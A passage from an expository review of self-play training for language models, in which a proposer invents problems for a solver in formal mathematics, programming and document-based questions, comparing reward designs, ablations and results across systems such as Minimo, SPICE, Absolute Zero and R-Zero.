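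Formal mathematics has the most reliable check. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a proposer needs to supply only a statement, and voting cannot make an invalid proof pass.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with only axioms and a network with no pretraining. At first the network would produce only gibberish, so Minimo lets it choose only symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. The network then guides a search for a proof. When the search succeeds, Minimo measures how probable the proof was under the current network, and treats the least probable tenth as "hard". It trains the network to produce statements of a requested difficulty and prompts it for hard ones.

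At first, the search could prove only 10 to 20 percent of the conjectures, so the researchers also used the failed searches. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and the system stores that statement with its proof. Without this step, the conjectures became and remained easy.

Minimo ran for five rounds of 200 conjectures each in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. In group theory, the average proof of a conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. The network also got better at proving theorems it had not trained on, from a logic textbook and an introductory game about natural numbers. Only the final version proved that $(n+1)+m = (n+m)+1$ for all natural numbers, which requires induction on the right variable.

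The conjectures were less impressive. An early one in group theory was $e = e$, where $e$ is the element that leaves every other unchanged. In the last round, the one with the longest proof was that if $e = (g^{-1})^2$, then $e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$. This conjecture is harder than the early one mostly because it is longer. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Minimo proves every statement from the axioms and can't use earlier results as lemmas.

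Later systems start from pretrained models. Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's self-play theorem prover, STP, rewards one role for proposing statements that the other can barely prove. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics, even when STP is prompted with varied statements.

The most thorough study of long training is *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, by Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026). They ran 200 rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model already specialized in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They aimed to solve as many as possible of 3,323 given problems, from school to undergraduate level. For each unsolved problem, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. The proposer's reward is the new problem's difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score for its relevance and clarity. The guide is a third copy of the model.

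After 6.3 million attempts, the trained model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solved with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimate that the method's eventual solve rate is 7 percent higher than that of reinforcement learning on the given problems alone.

They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

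| Version | What the proposer did | Effect on the given problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Kept writing short, related problems | Most solved |
| No guide | Drifted to long statements joined by "or" | Slightly fewer solved |
| Proposer not trained | Soon ran out of problems the solver could learn from | Fewer again |
| No guide and no given problem to start from | Wrote many difficult problems | No better than having no invented problems |

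Without the guide, over 80 percent of the invented theorems had a conclusion made of alternatives, compared with under 10 percent of the given ones, and the conclusions became almost ten times as long. The solver had more problems to train on but learned less from them. Its estimated eventual solve rate was only modestly lower, at 65.5 percent instead of 67.1, and these estimates can shift by about a point depending on which data are used to fit the curve.

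The last row is the most relevant to two learners on their own. Its proposer was rewarded only for difficulty, the checker was perfect, and nothing steered the proposer toward the problems people wanted solved. The proposed problems were hard and the proofs were correct, but practice on them did not carry over to the ones people wanted solved. A proposer can easily make problems harder by complicating their statements, as Minimo also showed.

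The solver can also stop the game. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a method that made its attempts too similar, it solved almost every problem either always or never. The proposer earns nothing in either case, so the two roles disengaged, as co-evolving populations do when they drift too far apart.

### Taking questions from documents

Documents can supply answers on any subject people have written about. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, give the proposer a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents. It writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The solver, again the same model, sees only the question. If a share $s$ of its eight answers are right, their variance is $v = s(1-s)$, and the proposer's reward is

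$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

The reward is 1 when half the answers are right, 0.37 when one in eight is, and 0.04 when all or none are.

One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and the Moon and the distance to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer used it to ask for the Moon's diameter. Later, it used the same passage to ask how far away a star must be for an alien moon of a given size and distance to cover it exactly. The solver had to work out that answer by proportion.

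Liu and colleagues trained four base models for 640 steps and reran the rival methods themselves. On 11 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 40.7 for *Absolute Zero* and 39.5 for R-Zero. The other three models gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points. Liu and colleagues report steady improvement over the whole run, with no collapse. Without the documents, Qwen3-4B reached only 40.7. The choice of reward mattered about as much. With the documents, *Absolute Zero*'s reward gave 40.7, R-Zero's 43.6 and the variance formula 44.9. The two better formulas favor questions the solver gets right half the time over those it almost never gets right.

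In the betting system's terms, the proposer in SPICE has a secret, the passage, and the solver has no veto. Suppose the proposer asks a question with four options about a detail that appears only in the passage. The solver can only guess, so on average two of its eight answers are right, and if exactly two are right, the proposer earns 0.82. The solver may memorize the detail but learns nothing that helps with other questions. The proposer's instructions call for questions that someone could answer without the passage, but the reward formula doesn't enforce this.

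### How much did the models already know?

A model can score higher after training without having learned anything new. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts. It then has an 87 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises the success rate from 2 to 60 percent greatly improves the model's score on a test that allows one attempt, even though the base model could already find the solution.

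One result in *Absolute Zero* strongly suggests that this accounts for much of the gain. The 7-billion-parameter programming model practiced only on programs, yet it improved by 15.2 points on mathematics and 5.0 on programming. It can hardly have learned much mathematics from the programs. More likely, practice in careful step-by-step reasoning let it use what it had read in pretraining.

A related control trains only the solver, which shows how much the gains depend on training the proposer. If they came from the proposer learning to find the solver's weak points, they should mostly disappear.

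| System and base model | Before training | Only the solver trains | Both roles train | Share of the gain without training the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero*, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 80% |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 68% |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 33% |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 32% |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 27% |

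The scores come from different sets of benchmarks, so only the last column is comparable between the two systems. Training the proposer helped every time, but its share of the gain ranged from a fifth to nearly three quarters. In SPICE, Qwen3-4B reached 43.0 when a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote all the questions, close to the 44.9 it reached with a proposer that learned. Much of the gain seems to come from a good supply of checkable questions, with or without competition.

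There is better evidence of new ability in formal mathematics. Minimo had no pretraining, so all of its proving ability came from training on its own conjectures, though its theorems were elementary. Bailey and colleagues' method outperformed sampling more and more proofs in parallel, which would have done as well if training only made the model better at producing proofs it could already find. Their method also solved nearly 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, but it made about 8 million attempts, while the reinforcement learning run stopped at 4 million.

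The toy language of Pu and colleagues is an intermediate case. The model had never seen it, and self-play with a gate raised its accuracy from 53 percent to between 60 and 63 percent. The improvement is real but much smaller than the rise from 14 to about 70 percent on Python, which the model knew from pretraining.

### Paying for difficulty instead of error

The check in these systems takes the place of the agreed experiment. An interpreter or proof checker settles the result by a procedure that neither role can change afterwards. But the two roles don't agree on the task, because the solver has to attempt whatever it receives. They don't really bet on the result, either. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer doesn't predict what its program will print. R-Zero's proposer writes an answer beside each question, but *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that the reward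 is calculated from the solver's vote instead.

The systems differ most from the 1997 betting design when the solver is confidently wrong. The betting design rewards these cases most, while language models in self-play learn to avoid them. Suppose the solver answers "even" in all eight attempts at the program that checks whether the sum of the first thousand primes is odd. In the betting design, a partner who knows the rule wins the full stake. In *Absolute Zero* the proposer earns nothing, because a problem nobody solves looks the same as an impossible one. In R-Zero it earns nothing because the solver's eight answers agree, and in SPICE it would earn 0.04.

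The training method is part of the reason. Reinforcement learning strengthens good attempts, so if all eight attempts are wrong, there is nothing to strengthen. In the 1997 system, the loser of a bet could copy the winner. A solver in *Absolute Zero* could train on the interpreter's output, but that would give it the answer without the reasoning.

Most of these games aren't zero-sum. In R-Zero, both roles gain as agreement rises towards one half, and their interests conflict only beyond that point. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes the two roles in theorem proving as cooperative. If both roles gain from a question, the rewards no longer guard against collusion, so the check or the filter has to.

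Newer rewards return to other ideas from the history of curiosity. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for an estimate of learning progress, as the 1991 agent did for its controller. Let $g_\tau$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on a set of reference tasks. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the proposed task changes the reference loss to approximately

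$$L_{\text{ref}} - \eta\, g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_\tau .$$

A task is therefore useful if its gradient points in the same direction as the reference tasks' gradient, and the system can calculate this without running the training step. Compared with *Absolute Zero*'s reward for difficulty, rewarding this alignment raised the average score by 1.5 points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics. In theorem proving, it matched 150 rounds of the older method with 40 percent less computing time. However, the method needs reference tasks, and in the programming experiments these came from outside the game.

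*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to a bet because it trains several variants of the solver and rewards the proposer when they disagree, in addition to R-Zero's reward for uncertainty. But the label still comes from a vote, now across all the variants' answers. If one variant has discovered the rule about primes and two have not, the vote goes against the one that is right. The 1997 modules would have settled the disagreement by running the program.
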